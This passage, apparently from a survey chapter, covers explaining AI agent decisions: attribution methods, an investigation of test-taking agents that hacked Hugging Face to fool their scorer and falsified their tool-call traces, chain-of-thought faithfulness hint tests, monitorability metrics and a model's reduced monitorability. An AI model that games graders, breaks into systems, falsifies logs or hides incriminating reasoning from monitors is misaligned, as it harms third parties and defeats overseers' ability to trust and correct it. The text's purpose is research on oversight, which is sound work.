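The incremental method did slightly worse overall than this crude rule. Leave-one-out did better, but many of the causes it found came immediately before the behaviour. When at least one other item separated the cause from the behaviour, it found only 12% of the causes for completed tasks, 37% for harmful actions and 45% for refusals.

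Some harmful actions also had a chain of contributing steps. Depending on the source of the runs, the three items that leave-one-out ranked highest included 64% to 90% of the steps that carried out the action, but only 21% to 29% of the earlier steps through which an attacker's influence spread.

In the suitcase run, leave-one-out would identify the note as the cause and miss the photo, because it deletes the photo from the record without rerunning the agent, so the note stays the same. Shapley values can also miss the photo.

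The benchmark's labels aren't fully reliable either. Language models wrote and checked them. Chen and colleagues also mention human review but describe only the automated checks. They acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations.

### Inferring a motive from 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI.

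The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the actions that had sent them. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board between July 7 and 13.

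The investigators conclude that the agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to find the answers to the test. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the required way, and many agents were already confident that theirs was one of them. Most of the messages before the attack were about joint projects to fool the scorer, and the attack grew out of one of these projects. Agents also lost interest when the attack revealed nothing useful about the scorer, although many of the runs ended at about the same time, which could explain much of the decline.

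This evidence makes the conclusion plausible, and the investigators state it cautiously. They could not test it directly by rerunning the agents with a full description of the scorer to see whether they still attacked, because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents. The inference also assumes that the agents' written reasoning reflects what caused their behavior.

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had falsified parts of the trace that recorded their tool calls. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. An explanation that repeated a false entry would still pass Vineis and colleagues' test of faithfulness, which only compares the explanation with the trace.

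Nobody could have read all of this material in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise it, and checked what they could by hand. Running the model used roughly $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. One AI analyst overlooked a large part of the data and another invented differences between two datasets. The summaries often reflected the point of view of the agent under investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents involved, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it deliberately misled them.

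As with rubrics, the results depended on the criteria. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in altering their transcripts, while a looser one found about 50%.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, could remove non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They say that some of their drafting decisions took account of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their findings. They are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

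## Whether stated reasoning mentions what drove the decision

The investigators' account of the Hugging Face attack depends heavily on what the agents wrote before they acted. This text, called stated reasoning or chain of thought, is the most convenient explanation available because a supervisor can read it without any special method. But it is neither a readable policy nor a post-hoc explanation, so its status is unclear.

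Suppose the suitcase agent writes "the seam looks worn and the company pays nothing for wear, so I should refuse", and then refuses. This sentence is a report of the agent's reasons, and it may also have helped to cause the refusal. It differs from a post-hoc explanation because the agent wrote it before refusing, and from a decision rule because the network could write the same sentence and then pay. The report can leave out a cause, such as the price of the case, or give one that had no effect, such as the seam. Editing the sentence and rerunning the agent can show whether the stated cause mattered, but finding a cause that the agent left out takes a different test.

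### Reasoning before the action, justification after it

If the company asks the agent the next day why it refused, the reply is a post-hoc explanation. The same model writes it, but too late to have influenced the refusal. The message the agent sends the customer with its decision has a similar weakness, because the model writes it after it has finished reasoning.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning and visible answers of 12 open-weight models. The models answered exam questions that came with misleading hints, and followed the hint in 10,506 cases. In 55.4% of these, the reasoning contained words related to the hint but the visible answer did not. In 11.8%, neither did. Short answers have to leave out most of the reasoning, which could explain some of the mismatch without the withholding that the title implies. Brevity is probably not the whole explanation, since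 the rate of mismatch ranged from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another.

Questions asked afterwards can still be useful if the model reasons again before it replies. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers asked models questions such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. A second model then looked for signs of the hint's influence. It found more when it could read the new reasoning, with a smaller improvement when it could read only the new reply. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

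### Adding a cue that changes the answer

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test for causes that a model's stated reasoning omits. The tester asks a question, asks it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, and checks whether the model switches to that answer. If it does, the cue presumably caused the switch, because nothing else has changed. The tester then checks whether the reasoning mentions the cue. For the suitcase agent, the company could rerun a claim with the added line "a supervisor thinks this is ordinary wear". If the agent now refuses a claim it had paid, and its reasoning discusses only the seam, the reasoning has left out the deciding factor.

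The cues in the original test included answers attributed to an authority and patterns in the position of the correct answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues systematically influenced the models' answers on a set of difficult language tasks, and that the written reasoning never mentioned them.

Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer in the question's metadata. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off.

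Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 of these runs, the model switched from its original answer to the hinted one. The share of these switches where the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did.

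How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's overall acknowledgment rate therefore depends on the tester's mix of hints.

The test also misses some influences. If the agent was already going to refuse, the supervisor's opinion may make refusal more likely without changing the outcome, so the test doesn't count that claim. The tester also has to think of the cue in advance. An agent that decides by the brand of the suitcase without saying so would pass every test that varies only the supervisor's opinion.

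### Mentioning a cue and relying on it

Suppose the suitcase agent writes: "A supervisor thinks this is wear. The seam does look worn, so I should refuse." The agent mentions the supervisor's opinion but gives the seam as its reason. Some evaluators would count this as acknowledging the cue, and others would not.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. The first searched the reasoning for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then passed any reasoning without a match to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer. The three classifiers counted the hint as acknowledged in 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of cases respectively.

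| Kind of hint | Cases | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (an authority suggests an answer) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unethically obtained information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grader (the answer comes from the scoring system) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

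For sycophancy hints, only the panel method found an acknowledgement in 883 cases, and only Claude found one in 2. Much of this difference arises because the panel method counts any text match as an acknowledgement, so the panel can add acknowledgements but can't overrule a match that is only a passing mention. The text search is harder to assess on its own, because the paper reports an overall rate of 74.4% but its rates for the five kinds of hint imply about 82%.

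The choice of classifier also changes the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the panel method, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Claude, both far above the 39% from Anthropic's test, although that test also used different prompts and another version of the model. The rates of two models are comparable only if the same classifier produced both.

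Young doesn't claim that any of the three classifiers is correct, and recommends reporting a range. For these data, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% to 82.6% of cases, depending on the classifier. A fourth classifier could easily fall outside this range, which is not a confidence interval. The suitcase company would probably care more about the lower figure, since a supervisor needs to know whether the opinion decided the claim, and a passing mention doesn't establish that.

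### Monitorability as a more modest aim

A company may only need a trace that lets a reader tell whether the agent did a particular thing, such as deferring to a supervisor or inventing evidence, rather than an explanation that lists every cause. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, calls this monitorability and defines it as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions. The monitor is usually a second language model.

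A later post, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the difference between faithfulness and monitorability with an agent that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is not completely faithful, but any reader who knows that fact can still follow it. Monitorability can fail because the text leaves out relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it. For example, reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that reads only English, even if the reasoning is faithful.

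OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. The evaluations are of three types, which differ in how the testers establish the truth that the monitor has to find.

| Type | How the testers know the truth | Example from the suite | Suitcase version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They add something and observe a change in behaviour | A medical case with the patient's own diagnosis added | A claim with the supervisor's opinion added |
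| Process | Only a few methods lead to the right answer | A physics question with three known solutions | A €300 case damaged in transit, where only the cap gives €200 |
| Outcome-property | The result reveals what the agent did | An impossible coding task, where passing the tests means cheating | A photo that won't open, where any description of it is invented |

The score combines two rates. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. If a monitor detects 80% of the claims in which the supervisor's opinion changed the decision and correctly passes 90% of the others, then

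√(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85

This is the geometric mean, but Guan and colleagues report its square, 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which penalises failures more heavily. A monitor that tosses a coin gets 0.25, and one that flags everything gets 0. Process evaluations use sensitivity alone, because a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model used a wrong method. Intervention evaluations adjust both rates.

The score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, so it can be used to compare agents that misbehave at different rates. But a company that uses the monitor also needs to know how common the behaviour is. Suppose the opinion changed the decision in 500 of 1,000 claims. The monitor would flag 400 of these and 50 others, so about 89% of its flags would be right. If the opinion changed only 10 decisions, the monitor would flag 8 of them and 99 others. Its score would still be 0.72, but only about 7% of its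 flags would be right.

Most of the models that Guan and colleagues tested were fairly easy to monitor. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only the tool calls and final answers. Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding about length, since longer reasoning can help a monitor overall even if the texts that omit a hint are long.

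Two kinds of task were especially difficult to monitor. OpenAI reports very low monitorability on a task that tests whether models side with the user when judging real-life disputes. Monitors also missed lies when a model lacked an essential tool or image but claimed to have finished the task. An agent can make such a claim without planning it, so its reasoning may contain no sign of the lie. The monitors in all these tests were OpenAI models, which may more easily understand the reasoning of other OpenAI models.

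### When the cue was only one possible cause

The hint test assumes that the cue caused any change in the answer. This is uncertain in any single case if the agent behaves differently from run to run. Suppose the company runs one claim 100 times without the supervisor's opinion and 100 times with it. The agent refuses the claim 20 times without the opinion and 80 times with it. The opinion must then account for at least 60 of the 80 refusals, but nobody can tell which ones, because each run happened either with the opinion or without it.

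Now suppose a monitor detects the opinion's influence in 40 of the 80 refusals. If all 40 flags belong to the 60 refusals that the opinion caused, the monitor has found 67% of them. If 20 of the flags belong to refusals that would have happened anyway, it has found only 20 of the 60, or 33%. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that such limits hold in general. Let p_1 and p_0 be the rates of refusal with and without the opinion, s the share of refusals with the opinion that the monitor flags, and R = (p_1 − p_0)/p_1. Then the share r of caused refusals that the monitor detects satisfies

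max{0, (s + R − 1)/R} ≤ r ≤ min{1, s/R}

In the example, R = 0.75 and s = 0.5. The limits also allow for the opinion having prevented some refusals while causing others. More runs make p_1, p_0 and s more precise but do not close the gap between the limits, because we still don't know what the same run would have done without the opinion. If the agent never refuses this claim without the opinion, the two limits coincide at r = s. Testers should therefore choose cases where the behaviour is rare without the cue.

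OpenAI's evaluations use the upper limit to measure sensitivity, so they can overstate how much a monitor detects. The choice of limit can change the conclusion. After one attempt by Fu and colleagues to make a small Qwen model more monitorable, its score on a set of logic questions rose by 12.45 points using the upper limit but fell by 6.22 points using the lower one. They note that Guan's team independently derived equivalent limits.

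Chance causes a separate problem when there are few runs. OpenAI's evaluations run each case 30 times with the cue and 30 times without. If a cue has no effect, random variation will make it look effective in roughly half the cases that show any difference. Guan and colleagues found that this made monitorability appear to fall late in one training run, on a test that gives the model a reason to answer badly on purpose. By then the model rarely did so, and the monitor was looking for reasons behind mostly ordinary mistakes. The team now uses 60% of the runs to select cases with a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score.

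### Whether a person could follow the reasoning

An easier check uses no cues and measures only how well a reader can follow the reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores two qualities from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, which must be in the same language as the question. Coverage is whether the reasoning contains every step the reader would need to reach the same answer. A language model does the scoring, so developers can apply the check to existing reasoning.

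Emmons and colleagues score only correct answers to hard questions. On an easy question, the model might work out the answer without its written reasoning and write a justification for it. A wrong answer may come from a confused model, whose poor reasoning would reflect a lack of ability more than a lack of transparency. They first confirmed that the scores fell when they scrambled the reasoning or deleted steps from it.

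All five models they tested scored between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum for legibility, and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. DeepSeek-R1 scored 98.1% for coverage, although it had acknowledged influential hints only 39% of the time in Anthropic's test. The two results are compatible because "The seam is worn, the company pays nothing for wear, so I refuse" is legible and contains every step a reader needs, even if the supervisor's opinion tipped the decision. A high score means that a person could reach the answer from the text, whether or not the model reached it that way. Emmons and colleagues present the scores as a way to notice early if reasoning is becoming unreadable or disappearing, and as a complement to tests in which a model deliberately tries to hide something.

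### Effects of training

Reinforcement learning usually rewards the result and leaves the model free to write whatever reasoning helps. This could make the reasoning more informative or teach the model to write less. Guan and colleagues tracked early versions of two large OpenAI models during training. Monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of one run. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. Two training runs can't establish what would happen with much more training.

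Results for small models are more mixed. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters on different kinds of tasks. Training on mathematics raised the monitorability score by as much as 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but 500 steps later it was 0.04 below that peak. Training on science tasks raised it by only 0.06. The best results came from mixtures that included instruction-following tasks, in which the model has to meet explicit requirements. Adding a stage of these tasks after other training raised the peak score from 0.54 to 0.64 for the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller one.

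Monitorability did not reliably improve with task performance. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains in monitorability mainly to a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt, and found no sign that the answers depended more strongly on the reasoning. A model that pays closer attention to the prompt may simply mention more of what is in it, which would help a monitor without making the written steps matter more to the decision.

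Developers can also train models directly for monitorability. Fu and colleagues tried three methods. Two teach a model to imitate a copy of itself that has extra guidance on describing the role of the added information. The third rewards reasoning and answers that a language model rates highly. All three generally improved the scores. The training data included cases in which the model considers the added information and rejects it. This matters because a model that learned to always say the added information influenced its answer would be no easier to monitor than one that never mentioned it.

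OpenAI trained a family of models of different sizes and found that a small model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Developers can therefore choose the smaller model to make monitoring easier, but it uses more computation and is slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

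### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports significantly lower scores at most output lengths. Because this comparison holds length roughly constant, shorter reasoning alone can't explain the decline.

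OpenAI adds that its evidence that Astra could escape detection comes mostly from tests where researchers told it to. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but the number of flags can also fall because a monitor misses more misbehaviour.

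The same difficulty affects any measure that relies on stated reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often the model thinks about how it will be graded or monitored. In a September 9 revision, OpenAI emphasised that the measure covers only thoughts the model puts into words. If a future model scored lower, OpenAI would need other evidence to know whether the model had fewer such thoughts or wrote fewer of them down.

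The cause of the decline is uncertain, but it may be that more capable models need to write less. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning. If a model can settle a claim without writing anything, the text it does write may have little to do with the decision. Greater ability might have this effect between generations of models even though Xiong and colleagues found no consistent link during training.

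The other explanation concerns the model's architecture. Some people have speculated that Astra is a looped model, which passes its data through the same layers several times for each token and so can compute more between one written word and the next. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested two looped models with four, six and eight passes on eight tasks. Under stress tests, monitorability fell with more passes on three of the tasks, in one case from 77.9% to 41.8%, and changed little on the other five. Looped models were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. The two models in the main test have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about a model as large as Astra.

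## Testing whether a written step changes the action

A monitor that reads the suitcase agent's reasoning may correctly predict a refusal even if the reasoning had no effect on the refusal. To find out whether the reasoning affects the action, a tester has to change the reasoning itself, rather than the input as in a hint test, and see whether the action changes.

### Replacing one step

Let s_k be the text the agent writes at step k (not its whole internal state, as in the formula for a trajectory). The notation do(s_k = s′_k), which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that the tester replaces this text with s′_k, whatever the agent would have written. The agent continues from there, and the tester compares its actions with those in unedited runs:

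effect of step k = P(refuse) − P(refuse | do(s_k = s′_k))

Replacing the note while keeping the photo the same separates the note's effect on the payment from the photo's. Comparing past claims with different notes would not do this, because claims with the note "transit damage" mostly have photos that show a crack, so the photo could explain both the note and the payment.

The tester also has to decide whether the agent should rewrite the steps between the edit and the action. If it does, the result includes any influence the edited step has through those later steps. Keeping the old text limits the result to the edited step's direct influence, but the reasoning may then contradict itself. The search for the decisive step in a failed run uses a similar replacement, but also corrects the later steps.

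### Four ways to edit the reasoning

Most current tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited a model's reasoning in four ways.

| Test | Edit | Result that would count against the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer | The answer stays the same, so the model had settled on it before the missing text |
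| Filler text | Replace the reasoning with rows of dots | The dots improve accuracy, so the model gains from extra computation that its text doesn't reveal |
| Inserted error | Put a mistake in one sentence and let the model continue | The answer stays the same, so the model may be ignoring its text |
| Paraphrase | Reword the beginning and let the model continue | Accuracy falls, so the wording may carry information that readers can't see |

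For the suitcase agent, early answering would mean stopping it after "the seam looks worn" and asking for a decision. Inserting an error would mean changing "wear" to "transit damage".

Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning averaged only four sentences. In the table below, the scores for the first two tests are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers edited the reasoning.

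| Questions | Cut short | Error inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model could answer nearly all the easy science questions without reasoning, so the written reasoning unsurprisingly had little effect on its answers there. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a written step can influence a decision without making it better.

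The dots did not improve accuracy on any of the tasks. This suggests that the model was not using the extra time for hidden reasoning, although rows of dots may also be too unlike its training text to be useful. Paraphrasing made almost no difference. The researchers reworded only the beginning of the reasoning because the last few sentences nearly always state the answer, and would still state it after rewording.

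Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, written reasoning changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than that of one with 175 billion, probably because the larger model could more often answer without it. They suggest choosing a less capable model where faithful reasoning is important. They also stress that each test rules out only one way for reasoning to be unfaithful, and that they had no independent record of the model's real reasoning to check the tests against.

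### Through the note or around it

The suitcase agent can use the photo again when it decides at step 4, so the photo can affect the refusal in two ways. It can have an indirect effect by leading the agent to write "wear" in its note, which then leads to the refusal. It can also affect the decision directly, whatever the note says.

Suppose the agent refuses a claim in 18 of 20 runs. The company changes "wear" to "transit damage" in the note, leaves the photo alone and runs the agent another 20 times. It then restores the note and swaps the photo for one that plainly shows a crack. Finally, it makes both changes together.

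| | Note says "wear" | Note says "transit damage" |
|---|---|---|
| Original photo | 18 refusals | 17 refusals |
| Photo of a crack | 4 refusals | 1 refusal |

indirect effect = 18/20 − 17/20 = 0.05

direct effect = 18/20 − 4/20 = 0.70

The written step accounts for little of the change in the refusal rate. Changing both the photo and the note lowers the rate by 0.85, which is 0.10 more than the sum of their separate effects, because the note has a slightly larger effect when the photo shows a crack.

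The note can be true even if its indirect effect is small. The agent may have looked at the photo again at step 4, seen wear and refused for the reason stated in the note. But an employee who corrects the note will rarely change the decision, and a supervisor can't assume that the agent's next refusal will depend on what it writes.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use the same division to study hints. Let x be a question and x_h the same question with a hint, and let c and c_h be the reasoning the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions,

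direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

In the second line, the model gets the original question without the hint, along with the reasoning it wrote when the hint was there. The researchers looked at reasoning that apparently never mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hint had changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer even with the hint gone. Similarly, a supervisor's opinion could lead the suitcase agent to write more about the seam and less about the crack without mentioning the supervisor.

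The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when the hint put the answer in the question's metadata, but smaller when the hint marked the answer with black squares. In Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the reasoning written with the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

The language model that checked the reasoning for mentions of the hint caught only 31% of them, so some of the reasoning that apparently left out the hint must have mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

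The other two tests, one that replaced the reasoning with dots and one that trained the model to unlearn single reasoning steps, gave conflicting results. Gemma-3-4B looked more faithful on the dots test and less faithful on the unlearning test, while Llama-3.2-3B did well on the unlearning test. A company that runs only one test could rank two agents in the wrong order for its purpose.

### Contradicting the first step

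In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) applied the intervention do(s_k = s′_k) to an agent built on GPT-4o. A program rewrote the first step of the agent's reasoning to contradict the original, and the agent generated the remaining steps from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how similar the new answer was to the old one. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions, 96% of science questions and 20% of mathematics questions. In one run, the program replaced the first step with a denial that humans cause global warming, but the agent still gave almost the same answer.

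The contrast with mathematics is plausible, since a model can recall a well-known fact but often has to work out a calculation. The exact figures are less reliable because the paper mentions both 500 questions and 30 audited runs, and 30 runs are too few to produce both the 92% and the 96%. The agent only answered questions, so the results don't show how an edit would affect a payment or another tool call.

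Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning was mostly theatre, but also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. If it wrote "that premise is wrong" and then answered correctly, the later text may well have determined the answer. The test shows that the agent did not need the edited first step, but it does not show that the agent's reasoning had no effect.

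### Edits with only one correct result

It is often debatable whether an answer should change after an edit to a written step. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into a decision. In one task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false, and each true statement adds a set number of points. If the tester flips one mark, adding up the points gives the new score. The other tasks involve checking facts through yes-or-no questions, querying tables and tracking the variables in a short program.

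The researchers first checked whether a model's decision followed from its own structure, then edited the structure and checked again. The table gives the averages for 12 models with 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters.

| Task | Decision fits the structure before the edit | Fits both before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 46% |
| Checking facts | 70% | 46% |
| Querying tables | 29% | 22% |
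| Tracking a program | 46% | 23% |

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the widest gap. On the programs, its decision fitted its own structure in 74% of cases, but it passed both checks in only 16%. Somov and colleagues think the more capable models worked out the result from the program itself instead of using the written structure. On the grading task, where the marks determine the score, larger models generally followed the edits better.

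The models were also more likely to follow an edit that made a correct structure wrong than one that corrected a wrong structure. This is a problem for the suitcase company, whose employees would mostly be correcting mistakes.

In a second experiment, a tool made the final calculation instead of the model. The model passed the structure to the tool, which applied the fixed rule and returned the decision. In most combinations of eight models and four tasks, the gap between the two checks fell below 3 percentage points. Two of the smallest models still had gaps of 18 and 26 points on the grading task, partly because they struggled to write a correct tool call.

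Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to the difficulty of the final calculation, but for the programs they blame models that bypassed the structure. The tool removes both problems, so the improvement alone can't show which was more important. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because the gap without the tool for Qwen-3 1.7B on fact-checking is 62 points in this comparison but 17 in the main results.

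In the equivalent design for the suitcase agent, the model would fill in "cause" and "price", and a short program would compute the decision from them. As with the rule list, this design would almost guarantee that the decision follows the recorded cause, even if that cause is wrong.

### Blocking the route around the text

Developers can also try to force a language model to base its answer on its written reasoning. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) first trains the model on examples where the question and the reasoning point to different answers and the correct response follows the reasoning. Then, while the model writes its answer, a mask hides the question but not the reasoning or the answer options.

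The study tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on one set of difficult school science questions.

| Change | Original model | With CASE |
|---|---|---|
| Dots replace the reasoning | 13.6% | 62.4% |
| Reasoning for a different answer replaces it | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| A different question, with the same reasoning | 32.4% | 0.8% |

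Deleting the original model's reasoning seldom changed its answer, but replacing it with reasoning for a different answer nearly always made the model give that answer. A tester who ran only one of these tests would conclude either that the reasoning hardly mattered or that it controlled the answer, depending on the test. Lanham and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern, in which inserting errors changed more answers than removing sentences did.

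CASE kept accuracy about the same (86.8%, compared with 86.2%). Some of its improvement on the test with dots is built in, because a model that can see neither the question nor any reasoning has little except the options to base its answer on, so the answer should often change. The mask alone raised the first figure to 56.0%, compared with only 14.0% for the training alone.

CASE did worse on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. For two of the three models, changing the question while keeping the reasoning changed the answer more often with CASE than without it. On such questions the mask has to leave the statement to be judged visible, which may be why the question still affected the answer directly, without going through the reasoning.

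Even with a complete mask, information about the question could reach the decision through the internal values that the network stores as it processes each word of the reasoning. The value stored at "seam", for example, could carry the price of the suitcase. Wang and colleagues count this as influence through the reasoning, although a person reading the text would not see it.

Researchers can study such hidden influences by editing the network's internal activity instead of its text. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models answer mathematics, logic and science questions both directly and after reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the models' internal activity into many features, which tend to match recognisable concepts. They then took the features that were active in both runs, removed them from the direct run, and measured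 how far the probability of the answer fell.

Removing these shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of other features had almost none. The degree of overlap predicted the size of the effect poorly. Half of all cases counted as having a large effect, compared with about 54% of cases with high overlap. Some influential concepts never appeared in the written reasoning.

This result is only indirect evidence about written steps. Both runs use the same question, so the question alone could activate the same features in each. The experiment shows that the direct answer depends on concepts that are also present after reasoning, but it does not show that writing the reasoning changed the answer.

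### Why an edit can mislead

An agent may treat an edited step as a mistake and correct it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct reasoning from nine models, disrupted it in seven ways at five points, and sampled eight continuations of each edited text. The models usually recovered, even from invented mathematical facts or an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph. They often wrote "Wait" soon after the edit and questioned the preceding text.

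An unchanged action can therefore mean that the agent ignored the text or that it read and rejected it. The tester can often tell which by reading the continuation. Making the agent act immediately after the edit also helps, because the agent can't write a correction first.

The same information can also appear in several steps. Suppose the suitcase agent writes "wear" at step 1 and repeats it in a summary at step 3, and either mention is enough to make it refuse. Editing only one has no effect, so testing each separately would suggest that neither matters. Only editing both would show that the agent relies on its notes. Khanzadeh proposes editing several steps at once but leaves this for future work.

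Edits may also be unlike anything the model would write. In the tests by von Recum and colleagues, having another model paraphrase the reasoning preserved its meaning but lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. Paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, with about 8% of sentences expressing doubt compared with about 15% normally. Paraphrasing early in the reasoning also made the reasoning about 60% shorter in several models. Lanham and colleagues found almost no effect from paraphrasing, but their model wrote only a few sentences.

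A changed answer may therefore reflect the style of an edit more than its content. To check this, the suitcase company could have the same editor reword the note so that it still says "wear", and use runs with that version as the baseline. It could also replace the note with a real one from a run in which the agent saw a cracked shell. Zaman and Srivastava similarly insert reasoning that the same model produced from a different input.

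The last problem is random variation. With 20 runs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect of 0.05 runs from about −0.15 to 0.25, so the note might have no effect or a fairly large one. The direct effect of 0.70 is clearly large, with an interval from about 0.48 to 0.92. Measuring the indirect effect to within 0.05 would take roughly 330 runs with each of the original and edited notes. Somov and colleagues avoid sampling by having the model always choose its most likely next token. This makes the result repeatable, but a deployed agent that samples its tokens may behave differently.

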